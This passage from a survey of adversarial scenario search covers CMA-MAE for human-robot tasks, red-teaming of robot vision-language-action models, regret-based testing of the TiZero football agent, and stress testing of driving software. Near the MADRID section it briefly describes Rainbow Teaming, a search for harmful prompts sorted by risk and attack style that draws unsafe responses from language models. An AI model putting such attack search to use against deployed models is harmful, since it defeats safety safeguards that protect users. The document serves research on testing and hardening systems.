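The inner search uses CMA-MAE, a successor to CMA-ME that Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022) introduced in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*. In MAP-Elites and CMA-ME, once a timeout worth 10 seconds occupies a cell, another timeout there counts as no progress at all. CMA-MAE gives each cell an acceptance threshold $t$, which starts low. When a candidate $\theta$ scores above the threshold, it enters the archive, and the threshold rises part of the way toward its score:

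$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f(\theta).$$

The algorithm ranks candidates by $f(\theta) - t$, using the value of $t$ from before the update. Bhatt and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting threshold of 0, so successive timeouts in one cell score 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. The search therefore stays in a promising region for a while before moving on. With $\alpha = 0$, the threshold never changes and the method behaves like CMA-ES. With $\alpha = 1$, it behaves essentially like CMA-ME.

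The threshold is particularly useful when many failures have the same score. If every scenario in a region times out, CMA-ME finds no further improvement once it has filled the cells there. In CMA-MAE, a timeout counts as an improvement of 9 in a cell that has received one before and 5.9 in a cell that has received five, so the search moves toward the cells it has visited least. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove this for an objective that is the same everywhere. Nikolaidis considers the ability to escape such flat regions critical for finding different types of failure.

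The soft threshold also lets weaker candidates replace stronger ones. After one timeout the threshold is only 1, so a scenario that takes 3 seconds would replace the one that timed out. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) therefore notes that implementations must store the best solutions separately.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis benchmarked CMA-MAE on the same kind of mathematical function on which CMA-ME had originally beaten MAP-Elites, but with a coarser grid. CMA-MAE filled 83 percent of the cells, compared with 51 percent for MAP-Elites and 43 percent for CMA-ME. They suspect that a coarse archive changes too quickly for CMA-ME to adapt. The gap was much smaller on a simulated robot arm, where at most about 80 percent of the cells can be filled, with CMA-MAE filling 79 percent, CMA-ME 76 percent and MAP-Elites 74 percent.

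CMA-MAEGA is a variant that uses gradients, which give the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. A simulator usually provides no gradients, but a neural network does. With two descriptors $m_1$ and $m_2$, the algorithm creates a candidate from the current scenario by

$$\theta' = \theta + c_0 \nabla f(\theta) + c_1 \nabla m_1(\theta) + c_2 \nabla m_2(\theta).$$

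If $m_1$ is the distance between boxes, positive values of $c_0$ and $c_1$ favor a longer predicted time and boxes farther apart. The algorithm only has to adapt the distribution of three coefficients, however many parameters the scenario has. Bhatt and colleagues tested the surrogate with both search methods.

### Repairing impossible arrangements

A search that moves boxes freely will put some of them off the table or inside one another, and the simulator cannot run such a scenario. Bhatt and colleagues repair it with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns are whole numbers, here yes-or-no choices. The solver looks for the valid arrangement that minimizes

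$$\sum_i (x_i - x_i')^2 + (y_i - y_i')^2,$$

where $(x_i', y_i')$ is the position that the search gave box $i$ and $(x_i, y_i)$ is the repaired position. Every box must lie within one of the table's permitted regions, and no two may overlap. The yes-or-no choices record which region a box is in and on which side of another box it stands. If two boxes overlap by 4 centimeters and both have room, the solver moves each by 2 centimeters, at a cost of 8, instead of moving one by 4, at a cost of 16.

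With repair alone, a box 1 centimeter beyond the table's edge and a box a meter beyond it both end up at the edge, so nothing steers the search back to the table. Bhatt and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the amount of repair from the objective during the search. Without this penalty, CMA-MAE did significantly worse, MAP-Elites did about as well as before, and none of the surrogate runs finished. The search in those runs moved to extreme positions where the surrogate's predictions were wrongly high, and the runs ended in numerical errors before retraining could correct the predictions.

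### Results with and without the surrogate

The table shows average QD-scores after 10,000 simulations, over five trials for the surrogate methods and ten for the others.

| Method | Shared control | Archive I | Archive II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with CMA-MAEGA | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |
| Surrogate with CMA-MAE | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| CMA-MAE alone | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
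| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |

Bhatt and colleagues show coverage only in heatmaps, but a minimum can be calculated from the QD-scores. A shared-control scenario can score at most 10 seconds, so a QD-score of 21,400 requires at least 2,140 filled cells, or 86 percent of the archive. MAP-Elites filled 63 percent in the earlier study. For Archive I, where a scenario can score at most 100 seconds, the best method must have filled at least 64 percent.

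The surrogate accounts for only part of the improvement. In shared control, replacing MAP-Elites with CMA-MAE raised the QD-score by 53 percent, and adding the surrogate raised it by up to another 19 percent. On Archive I, each change added about 29 percent. On Archive II, neither surrogate method was significantly better than MAP-Elites. Small random shifts of the boxes produce many different path lengths there, so MAP-Elites could fill cells easily. Gradients helped in shared control, hurt on Archive I and made no significant difference on Archive II.

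The searches with the surrogate also found shared-control failures in which the operator steered almost perfectly and the bottles stood far apart. MAP-Elites found none there, so a tester could have mistaken that part of its archive for safe. The failures may have been slow runs rather than timeouts, since Nikolaidis later reported no timeouts beyond a certain distance.

Querying and retraining the networks also takes time. Bhatt and colleagues plotted QD-score against hours and found that the surrogate saved time in the shared-workspace task, where complete runs took 12 to 24 hours. In shared control, where a simulation takes seconds, the surrogate methods needed longer to catch up with the others but eventually overtook them. Bhatt and colleagues therefore recommend a surrogate only for slow simulations, which would include many military ones.

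Bhatt and colleagues also ran an experiment for Archive I that is more relevant to finding adversaries, because the search controlled the person's speed and rationality as well as the boxes' positions. CMA-MAE alone scored 120,687, practically the same as the 120,790 it reached with the surrogate, and the gradient version scored only 106,573. They suggest that small changes in the person's behavior alter the outcome much more than small changes in the boxes' positions, which makes prediction harder. This is a single task with few trials, but it suggests that a surrogate may help least when the search varies the adversary's behavior. The search found the same kinds of failures as before, perhaps because the limits on speed and rationality ruled out very slow or irrational people.

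### Delays on a real table

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios from the archives with a real robot arm, a user who acted out the simulated person's movements, and a camera that tracked the user's hand.

In one example, the person has labeled box 1, the robot has stamped box 3, and box 2 is closer to the robot than box 1. The robot therefore chooses box 2 if the person is heading for box 1 or box 3, and chooses box 1 only if the person is heading for box 2. If all three goals seem equally likely, box 2 gets two thirds of the weight, and the robot sets off toward it. The person is also going to box 2, and by the time the robot has inferred this, it has to go all the way back to box 1. The calculation, as Bhatt and colleagues describe it, still treats box 1 as a possible goal for the person, who has already labeled it. If that goal were excluded, boxes 1 and 2 would get equal weight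 in this example.

In another scenario, the robot infers the person's goals correctly but still loses a lot of time. It moves in a straight line from one part of the table to the other, which brings the arm close to its joint limits or to hitting itself, so it has to stop and plan a new route. In the third, the partners work smoothly on different boxes until both need the last one, and one has to wait.

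In the fourth scenario, a serious misreading does little harm. The robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the wrong box and slows down, but it is going to a box that the person doesn't need yet, and the team finishes in 77 seconds. A misreading also did little harm in a search for fast scenarios. The robot at one point assigned 0.8 to a wrong box, but the boxes were close together and it could switch between them quickly, so the team finished in 31 seconds.

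The search also exposed small mistakes in the simulation's model of the robot, which put some positions out of reach that the real arm could reach. Bhatt and colleagues then corrected the mistakes.

Like the earlier joystick demonstration, these trials show that the failures can happen with a real robot, but not how often they do. Bhatt and colleagues decided against a study with freely acting users because the failures are so rare that it would need very many participants, and because unexpected robot movements could endanger them.

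### What still limits the framework

Nikolaidis's 2024 review combines these parts into a four-step cycle: choose parameters, generate the scenario, evaluate it, and update the archive. To make scenes more realistic, he proposes searching the inputs of a generative model trained on human-made examples and repairing its output. His group had used this approach to generate kitchen layouts for the cooperative game Overcooked, including some in which two players constantly got in each other's way.

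According to the review, the search itself becomes harder in more complex scenarios. CMA-ES tracks how each pair of parameters varies together, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Simplified versions perform nearly as well as CMA-MAE in many tasks with a small fraction of the computation. Adding descriptors is harder. One option is to spread a fixed number of cells evenly over the range of behaviors, but each cell then becomes so large that new candidates tend to fall into the same one, and the search stops exploring.

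Bhatt and colleagues add that they used only one type of object and simple models of people. Their system also doesn't explain why a scenario fails.

### Later tests of robot policies

More recent work applies the same methods to vision-language-action models, neural networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used CMA-MAE to find scenes in which three such models fail. Each scene had 25 parameters, which set the object positions, camera, lighting and colors. A repair step kept each scene consistent with the instruction. For example, if the instruction mentioned a bowl next to a plate, the bowl had to stay near the plate. The researchers also describe a related method, Q-DIG, which keeps the scene fixed and searches for accurate instructions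 that make the model fail.

Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations at the start of each run, compressed them to two numbers and used those as the descriptors instead of choosing properties such as distance or clutter. Scenes therefore count as different when the model processes them differently. This addresses a problem that *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) raises for generated robot scenes, that different layouts don't necessarily require different capabilities. However, the two numbers captured only about half of the variation in the activations, and they have no plain meaning, so a tester can't read from such an archive how far apart two objects must be.

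The objective was the failure rate over four runs, except that a scene scored zero if all four runs failed. Zhao and colleagues wanted scenes with at least one success because they used the successful runs to retrain the model. For pure testing, this rule is a drawback because it discards many of the worst scenes. A scene with a true failure rate of 80 percent has a 41 percent chance of failing all four runs, which would give it the same score as a scene with no failures.

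With a budget of 3,200 runs per search, plain CMA-ES found about as many usable scenes as the QD search for two of the models, but its scenes were less varied. For the strongest model, π0.5, the QD search found more usable scenes. π0.5 succeeded in 98 percent of runs on the standard tasks but only 38 percent on QD scenes held back for evaluation. After retraining on its successful runs in the other QD scenes, it succeeded in 82 percent of runs on the held-back scenes and 96 percent on the standard tasks. After π0-FAST was retrained, its success rate rose only from 55 to 56 percent on its own QD scenes and fell from 97 to 90 percent on the standard tasks. Averaged over all four test sets, π0.5 did almost as well after retraining on CMA-ES scenes (79 percent) as on QD scenes (81 percent).

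*HolidayFactory 1.0* also notes that nobody has exhaustively tested whether performance across generated scenes predicts performance in the real world. Zhao and colleagues tried their retrained models on a real arm, with 20 attempts per model at each of two bowl-grasping tasks. The model retrained on QD scenes guided the gripper to the bowl more consistently than the others, which often sent it to the same wrong spots. This is evidence that the retraining carried over to a real robot, but the trials did not check whether the scenes that failed in simulation would also fail on a real table.

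## A map of a football-playing agent's weaknesses

If a system fails a scenario every time, the tester still doesn't know whether the system has a fault or no system could have succeeded. The robot-arm studies mainly handled this by limiting the search, for instance by letting the simulated operator stray only a few centimeters. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) instead changed the objective in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. Their method, MADRID, scores a scenario highly only if another player does better in it than the system under test. They used it to test TiZero, a program that plays football in a video game.

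### The team under test

Google Research Football simulates full 11-a-side matches, including the offside rule. The program TiZero controls a team's ten outfield players, and the game's own software plays the goalkeeper. Each outfield player chooses separately among 19 actions, such as sprinting, passing and shooting. Lin, Huang and colleagues trained TiZero for 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics cards, mostly against earlier copies of itself (*TiZero*, 2023). In a comparison with six other programs, it won 85 percent of its matches and lost 6.5 percent. Its skill rating was 45.2, compared with 37.2 for the next best program and 24.9 for the hardest opponent built into the game.

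Samvelyan and colleagues argue that such training can leave weaknesses that don't show up in a win rate. Teammates that share one neural network, as TiZero's do, get used to coordinating in familiar situations, and the team gets used to the opponents it trained against.

### Regret and unwinnable situations

Regret is the gap between the best result that anyone could have achieved in a situation and the result that the tested system achieved. Nobody knows the best possible way to play football, so Samvelyan and colleagues substitute a reference policy, which is simply another program that can play the same game. For a starting situation $\theta$, a reference policy $R$ and the tested policy $T$, they estimate

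$$\text{regret} = V_\theta(R, T) - V_\theta(T, T).$$

Here $V_\theta(A, B)$ is 1 if team $A$ scores, −1 if team $B$ scores, and 0 if neither scores before time runs out. The first term comes from a game between the reference policy and TiZero. For the second term, TiZero replaces the reference policy and plays against a copy of itself, with the players and ball starting in the same positions. The game is partly random, so the researchers average over four repetitions.

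These invented situations show what the subtraction does:

| Starting situation | Reference result | TiZero result | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other team's striker has the ball in front of an open goal | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| An easy chance that both policies take | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A difficult angle, from which the reference scores in 3 of 4 games and TiZero in 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A position from which the reference counterattacks and scores, while TiZero concedes | 1 | −1 | 2 |

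If the search scored situations only by how badly TiZero does, the first and last situations would tie for the top score. The first is also much easier to find, so the search would fill the archive with open goals. The first situation has zero regret because the reference policy could not prevent the goal either.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, had already used this argument for training agents. In their maze example, an adversary that earns points whenever the agent fails will wall off the goal completely. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the adversary for the difference between the two agents' results. The adversary then earns nothing for a sealed maze, since neither agent can solve it. PAIRED trains its second agent during the process, whereas MADRID uses existing policies.

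Unless it is due to luck, positive regret in MADRID shows that a better result was possible, because the reference policy achieved it. The true gap may be larger than the measured one, since a perfect player would do at least as well as any reference. Zero regret therefore doesn't show that TiZero played well, because the reference policy may have played just as badly.

### Fifty-one reference policies and 8,160 cells

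A starting situation consists of 42 numbers, the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. The archive's first two dimensions are the ball's starting coordinates, which are divided into 160 cells across the field, and its third is the reference policy. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies: 48 snapshots of TiZero from different stages of its training and the game's built-in easy, medium and hard bots. The archive therefore has 8,160 cells.

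Using many reference policies helps because a policy that is weaker overall may still be better in particular situations. Each reference has its own layer of the archive, so a situation where the easy bot does slightly better than TiZero doesn't compete with one where a late snapshot does much better.

The search follows MAP-Elites and uses CMA-ME to adapt how it shifts the players and the ball. Each new situation keeps the reference policy of the one it came from. Each game lasted at most 128 steps, about 13 seconds of a five-minute match, and ended early if either team scored. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one graphics card and ten processors, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

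The tester can fill a given cell just by putting the ball there, but it is hard to arrange the 20 players so that TiZero does badly and the reference does not.

### What building on earlier finds adds

The two baselines separate the effect of keeping an archive from the effect of building on it. The random baseline samples new situations and keeps no archive. The targeted baseline keeps the same kind of archive as MADRID, with the best situation in each cell, but samples every situation from scratch.

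The random baseline's average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero was still somewhat better than the reference policies on arbitrary arrangements of players. Many of these arrangements would look strange in a real match, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone was not what made TiZero do worse than those policies elsewhere.

The targeted baseline did about as well as MADRID at first but then fell behind. Both kept the best situation per cell, so the later gap comes from MADRID using stored situations as starting points. Suppose a weakness appears only when three particular players are each in the right tenth of the field. Random sampling gets all three right about once in 1,000 tries. If each correctly placed player raises the regret a little, a search that keeps one player's position while varying another's needs only about 10 tries per player, or 30 in all. This advantage disappears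 if the regret doesn't rise until all three are in place.

Similar failures also have to lie near one another for this to work. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) offers some support from three much simpler control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The failures of agents trained with different algorithms mostly formed clusters in the space of test inputs, although some were isolated. A search that starts from earlier finds is well suited to the clusters but has no particular advantage in finding the isolated failures.

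In about 90 percent of the situations that MADRID produced, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference team scored against TiZero in about 70 percent of cases, and most of the rest ended without a goal. MADRID found situations with high regret all over the field, but regret tended to be highest when the ball was near the goal that the reference team was attacking. One situation reached a regret of 1.75, close to the maximum of 2. Later snapshots of TiZero exposed larger gaps than earlier ones, and the built-in bots did about as well as snapshots from the middle of training.

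Some of this regret may be due to luck. If the reference and TiZero both score from a position half the time, the true regret is zero, but with only four games each, the estimate will still be 0.5 or higher about 14 percent of the time. The archive then keeps the highest estimate for each cell. The targeted baseline benefits from the same luck, so luck probably doesn't explain MADRID's lead over it. But the regret values could still be too high, so anyone planning to repair TiZero should first replay the stored situations many more times.

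### Eleven weaknesses

The archive stores positions and scores but no explanations. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the situations with the highest regret and named eleven weaknesses.

Several of TiZero's weaknesses involve finishing. It shoots from narrow angles where the reference policies first move the ball toward the center. It keeps sprinting while it shoots and misses easy chances, whereas the reference policies stop sprinting first and score more often. Sometimes it hesitates until the goalkeeper or a defender takes the ball, which was the most common weakness that the built-in bots exposed. At other times, an attacker runs away from a loose ball that it could reach before the goalkeeper. TiZero also tends to shoot when a teammate is better placed, while all three built-in bots pass.

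In defense, TiZero tries to block opponents instead of tackling them, and its players sprint all the time. An opponent who moves slowly with the ball can get past them, and in one example walks past three defenders and scores. In other situations, a defender takes a poor path and leaves the attacker room to shoot. Constant sprinting seems to contribute to both the missed shots and the trouble with slow opponents.

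The remaining weaknesses are stranger. TiZero's players sometimes shoot at their own goal when under no pressure, or run back and forth with the ball without advancing. In some situations the team runs back to defend while the ball is near the opponent's goal, leaving one attacker without support.

TiZero also passes to teammates who are clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick. From the same position, the reference player keeps the ball, runs toward the goal and scores. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. Missing information is an unlikely cause, because Lin and colleagues included markers for potentially offside teammates in the network's inputs. TiZero apparently never learned to use these markers reliably in these situations.

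The weakness in passing is surprising because Lin and colleagues cited passing as evidence of TiZero's teamwork. TiZero averaged 19.2 passes per match, compared with 11.5 for the hardest built-in bot, and had more than six times as many assists. The two findings are compatible because TiZero passes more overall but misses certain passes that a much weaker program makes, which an average over whole matches doesn't show.

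However, the archive is organized by where the ball starts, not by the kind of weakness. If an offside pass and an own goal can both occur with the ball in the same cell and the same reference policy, the archive keeps only the one with the higher regret. The extra layers reduce this problem, since the layer for another reference policy may keep the other weakness. The researchers also don't report how often each weakness occurs in ordinary matches. Regret shows that a better result was possible from a position, but that position may never come up in normal play.

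These findings cover only TiZero, the strongest agent available for this game when Samvelyan and colleagues tested it. They left retraining it on the discovered situations to future work, so the study doesn't show whether the weaknesses could be fixed without creating others.

### Fixed opponents and imperfect references

MADRID mainly varies where the players start, and the opponent's strategy does not evolve during the search. The slow-running attackers show that a reference policy can be a troublesome opponent, but only 51 such policies are available, and none learns to exploit TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues mention a different kind of attack, in which other researchers trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo, even though amateurs could easily defeat those opponents. A search over starting positions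 with fixed opponents could easily miss a weakness of this kind.

Regret can also guide a search over opponents. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an algorithm that trains an adversary so that a fixed reference agent does well with it but the tested agent does badly. This avoids adversaries that would make any agent do badly.

Both approaches need a reference that is sometimes better than the system under test. MADRID's references don't have to be better overall, so they are easier to find, and saved training snapshots are a convenient source for any system that learns. But 48 of the 51 references were earlier versions of TiZero, and they probably share many of its weaknesses. If all 48 handle a situation as badly as TiZero does, their layers show no regret there, and only the three built-in bots could reveal the weakness.

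A reference can also do better than the agent without being more skilled. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two closed doors, and each player may open only one. When the prize is on the right, a player who always opens the left door has a regret of 1 compared with a player who always opens the right door. Neither player is more skilled, and training can't help either of them guess. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that randomness or hidden information can make some regret impossible to remove. Having 51 references makes it more likely that one of them happens to have the habit that suits a given situation.

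How regret is estimated also matters. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the approximations of regret used by methods for training agents tracked the agent's success rate instead, so agents spent much of their training on tasks they had already mastered. MADRID estimates regret more directly, by having the reference policy play each situation.

### Other ways to rule out hopeless tests

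Research on self-driving cars has since used related filters. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) replays each generated traffic scenario with an expert program driving the car to sort solvable scenarios from unsolvable ones, then searches the solvable ones for those most likely to make the tested program crash. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses a physics-based measure of feasibility to find scenarios that are physically manageable but too hard for the tested controller. Such a measure can work for driving because physics determines whether a car has room to stop or swerve, but no comparable calculation shows whether a football position is winnable.

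*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) stays closer to MADRID by measuring regret, or how much worse a driving program does than a reference program under the same attack. It also proves that, because the reference's result is constant once the attack is fixed, minimizing regret changes the driving program in the same direction as maximizing its own score. Subtracting the reference's score therefore matters much more for choosing which scenarios to test than for training on a given one.

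In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, released publicly in December 2025, Samvelyan (2024) argues that adversarial evaluation should be part of developing a system and not just a final check. His next project, Rainbow Teaming, applied the idea to language models. Its archive sorts harmful prompts by type of risk and style of attack, and another language model judges which of two prompts draws the more unsafe response. The thesis lists the method's fixed categories and limited grid size as weaknesses, and suggests letting the search discover new categories and storing several prompts per cell. Similar changes to MADRID would let it keep both an offside pass and an own goal that start from the same part of the field.

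## Another driver evolved to behave in unexpected ways

MADRID varied where the players stood but didn't change its opponents' strategies. *EvoDriver* (Zilberman, Chan and Cheng, 2026) evolves the strategy itself. It uses novelty search to change the program that drives an adversary car, so that a self-driving car on the same road reacts in as many different ways as possible. The search doesn't reward crashes or near misses. Zilberman, Chan and Cheng presented the work in April 2026 at SEAMS, a conference on software that adapts itself while it runs.

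Zilberman and colleagues contrast this with what they call top-down testing, in which developers decide what the car must achieve or avoid and then search for test cases that check it. They argue that nothing directs such a search toward the unintuitive parts of the search space, where some of the edge cases are. Developers also have to tune the objectives by hand, which takes a lot of work and builds in their assumptions about what can go wrong.

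### A driver made of rules

EvoDriver uses genetic programming, which evolves programs instead of fixed lists of numbers. Each program is a behavior tree, a format that game designers and roboticists often use for controllers. The tips of the tree are checks, such as whether another car is within 15 meters, and actions, such as braking. The branching points determine which of them run. A "sequence" runs its branches in order until one fails, and a "fallback" runs them in order until one succeeds. The controller goes through the tree repeatedly during a run, so the driver keeps reacting to traffic.

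A small tree for a merge lane could be a fallback with two branches. The first brakes if the tested car is within 15 meters, and the second accelerates otherwise. This driver speeds up until the tested car gets close, then brakes in front of it. Genetic programming can replace one tip of the tree or swap whole branches between two trees. If "brake" becomes "drift toward the next lane", the driver crowds the tested car once it comes within 15 meters. A single replacement can produce a new maneuver, whereas a small change to one number usually produces a slightly different version of the old one. Many replacements will also produce useless drivers, such as one that brakes at the start and never moves again.

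A driver controlled by an evolved tree can change its maneuver in response to what the tested system does, unlike the robot arm's simulated operator. An engineer can read the tree's rules to see what the driver was reacting to.

### Novelty in the tested car's response

Zilberman and colleagues evolve the second driver but look for diversity in the tested car's response. Many new maneuvers have no effect on that car. If the second driver weaves, stops and reverses 200 meters behind the tested car, and the tested car continues at the same speed each time, its responses don't count as novel. Nearly identical maneuvers can also produce different responses. If the second driver cuts in 12 meters ahead in one run and 9 meters ahead in another, the tested car might slow gently in the first and swerve in the second. The search has then found a point at which the tested car's behavior changes.

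Zhao and colleagues sorted scenes by how a robot's neural network processed them, and *BehAVExplor* (2023) uses a learned model to characterize the tested car's behavior. It searches for different kinds of safety violations because redundant failures waste testing time and add to the analysis work.

Novelty search leaves it to the tester to define how far apart two responses are. For cars, one option is a measure that Corso and colleagues used in a different kind of search. It divides each car's path into $n$ consecutive segments, finds the average position $c^i$ within each segment, and averages the distances between matching positions:

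$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert .$$

Suppose the average positions in three segments are 5, 15 and 25 meters along the road when the car drives normally, and 5, 12 and 14 meters when it brakes. The differences are 0, 3 and 11 meters, and the distance between the two responses is their average, about 4.7 meters. However, a car that covers the same stretch at a steady 30 kilometers per hour instead of 60 has the same average positions, so the measure treats the two runs as identical. A tester who cares about speed would have to include it in the comparison.

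Zilberman and colleagues tried EvoDriver in several traffic scenarios, including a merge lane and an angled intersection. They report that the evolved drivers produced diverse test cases and revealed undesirable behavior in the tested car, including many edge cases that might otherwise have gone undetected. They describe the framework as a proof of concept. Establishing that other methods would have missed these cases requires comparing EvoDriver to a search that aims for failures, with the same amount of testing, because diversity alone doesn't show this.

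### Adaptive stress testing and the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) has almost the opposite aim. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it as a framework for finding the most likely path to a failure, and demonstrates it on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. The tester needs a simulator but doesn't need to know how the system works inside. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, controls the system's surroundings step by step and tries to cause a failure through events that are as likely as possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, discovered likelier failures than tree search and did so more efficiently.

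In the crosswalk scenario that Corso and colleagues used, the tested car runs a simple driving program that stays in its lane and keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead. At every time step, AST chooses six numbers for each pedestrian: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a failure occurs,} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out without one,} \\ -M & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

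Here $d$ is the distance between the car and the pedestrian in meters, and $M$ measures how unusual the chosen action is. A run that ends with the pedestrian 3 meters away loses 13,000 points, plus the penalties for unusual actions along the way. The $d$ term makes the penalty smaller when the car ends closer to the pedestrian, so the program can measure its progress toward a failure. If two failures have action penalties that total 25 and 40, the first scores higher because its events are less unusual.

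This reward produced only one type of failure. Corso and colleagues generated 25 failures in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, counting any approach closer than half a meter as a failure. In all 25, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it, which no driving program could have prevented. The reward probably encourages such failures because walking steadily toward a stationary car involves few unusual movements, even though real pedestrians have little reason to do it. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019) describe the same lack of variety in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, but both also worked on the earlier study, so this is not independent confirmation.

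Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a preference for likely events can also keep AST from finding any failure, because the program may learn to take only likely actions. Guidance such as the distance term $d$ helps, but a tester may not know what guidance to give. They used Go-Explore, which stores situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. It found failures without the distance term in pedestrian-crossing scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. This result supports the complaint about hand-tuned objectives, although they still looked for failures and did not reward novelty for its own sake.

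### Asking for different failures, or for the car's own mistakes

Corso and colleagues made two separate changes to the reward. To get more variety, they replaced the zero reward for a failure with a bonus proportional to that failure's average distance from the best failures found so far, using the path measure above. This works much like a novelty score, except that only failures get the bonus, so a run in which the car does something new but harmless gets none.

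With the same number of search iterations as before, the 25 failures looked like this:

| Failure | Original reward | With the bonus for difference |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian causes the close approach | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car brakes too little and gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car gets too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

The bonus exposed two possible faults in the driving program that the original search had missed. But pedestrians still caused 60 percent of the failures. A pedestrian can walk up to a stopped car along many different paths, and the measure counts each path as different, although engineers learn the same thing from all of them.

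The other change targets these unavoidable failures directly. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that define a minimum safe distance and what each party must do when the distance becomes too short. For a car traveling at speed $v_1$ behind another at speed $v_2$, with no reaction delay, the safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \frac{v_1^2}{2a_1} - \frac{v_2^2}{2a_2},$$

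or zero if the result is negative. Here $a_1$ is the braking that the rear car must at least achieve and $a_2$ is the hardest braking the front car can do. In other words, the rear car must be able to stop even if the front car brakes as hard as possible. Corso and colleagues set both values to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. At 12.5 meters per second behind a car going 11.1, the required gap is then 2.4 meters. They assumed no reaction delay because the simulated car had none. With a delay of one second, and the slight acceleration that their settings permit during it, the full rule would require about 17 meters. They warn that industrial users should choose these values carefully, since they affect which failures the search finds.

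Under this reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a set share of the time steps. Corso and colleagues trained AST with and without this condition in a scenario with one pedestrian and sampled 1,000 runs from each version. Without the condition, most of the collisions were not the car's fault. In a typical one, the car slows down and the pedestrian walks into its side as it passes. With the condition, the car broke the rules in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car and sensor errors keep it from stopping.

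They left combining the two rewards to future work. The combination would be useful because the bonus for difference still accepts blameless failures, and the RSS rule alone doesn't stop the search from repeating one improper maneuver 25 times.

Lee also describes differential AST, a variant that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Like MADRID's regret, it compares the tested system with a reference instead of relying on rules about blame. If both cars stop and a pedestrian walks up to both, the scenario is excluded.

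### Failure likelihood and diversity as joint goals

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, tested what happens when a search for failures also aims for diversity. They started with INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella that uses the records of an agent's training to learn which starting conditions are likely to make it fail. INDAGO searches for the conditions with the highest predicted probability of failure. The new version, INDAGO-Nexus, also aims to choose conditions unlike those it has already chosen.

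INDAGO-Nexus works as follows:

1. Start from conditions in which the agent failed during training.
2. Recombine and change them, and keep those that do best on the two goals. The surrogate predicts the failure probability, so the tool does not run the simulator at this stage.
3. When progress stalls or the search reaches its limit, pick one set of conditions from the Pareto front and add it to the archive.
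4. Start again, now measuring diversity against the larger archive.
5. At the end, run everything in the archive on the real agent in the simulator to see which conditions cause failures.

In step 3, the tool can pick either the most likely failure or the "knee point", where gaining a bit more of one goal would mean losing a lot of the other. Suppose three candidates have predicted failure probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, and their distances from the archive are 1, 8 and 9. The first candidate is the most likely failure. The second is the knee point, because its failure probability is only slightly lower than the first's but it is much farther from the archive.

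Bartlett and colleagues tested three agents. One parks a car among other parked cars, one drives a car along a winding track without leaving it, and one controls a walking humanoid robot. None of these scenarios includes an active adversary. The search sets conditions such as the parked cars' positions, the turns of the track, or the robot's initial joint positions and speeds.

After the tests, the researchers grouped the agent's recorded movements and counted each group as one type of failure. Their variety score measures how evenly the failures are spread over such groups, with 0 meaning that all of them fall into one group. The table shows medians over 50 runs, with INDAGO-Nexus first and INDAGO second.

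| Agent | Distinct failures | Variety of starting conditions | Variety of the agent's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 7; 5 | 64; 0 | 62; 49 |
| Self-driving car | 5.5; 3 | 57; 62 | 72; 34 |
| Humanoid | 1; 1 | 0; 29 | 0; 0 |

The parking agent shows the clearest benefit. INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO, with a median of 10 compared with 14.5, but an engineer examining them would see more types, because INDAGO's parking failures typically all came from similar starting conditions.

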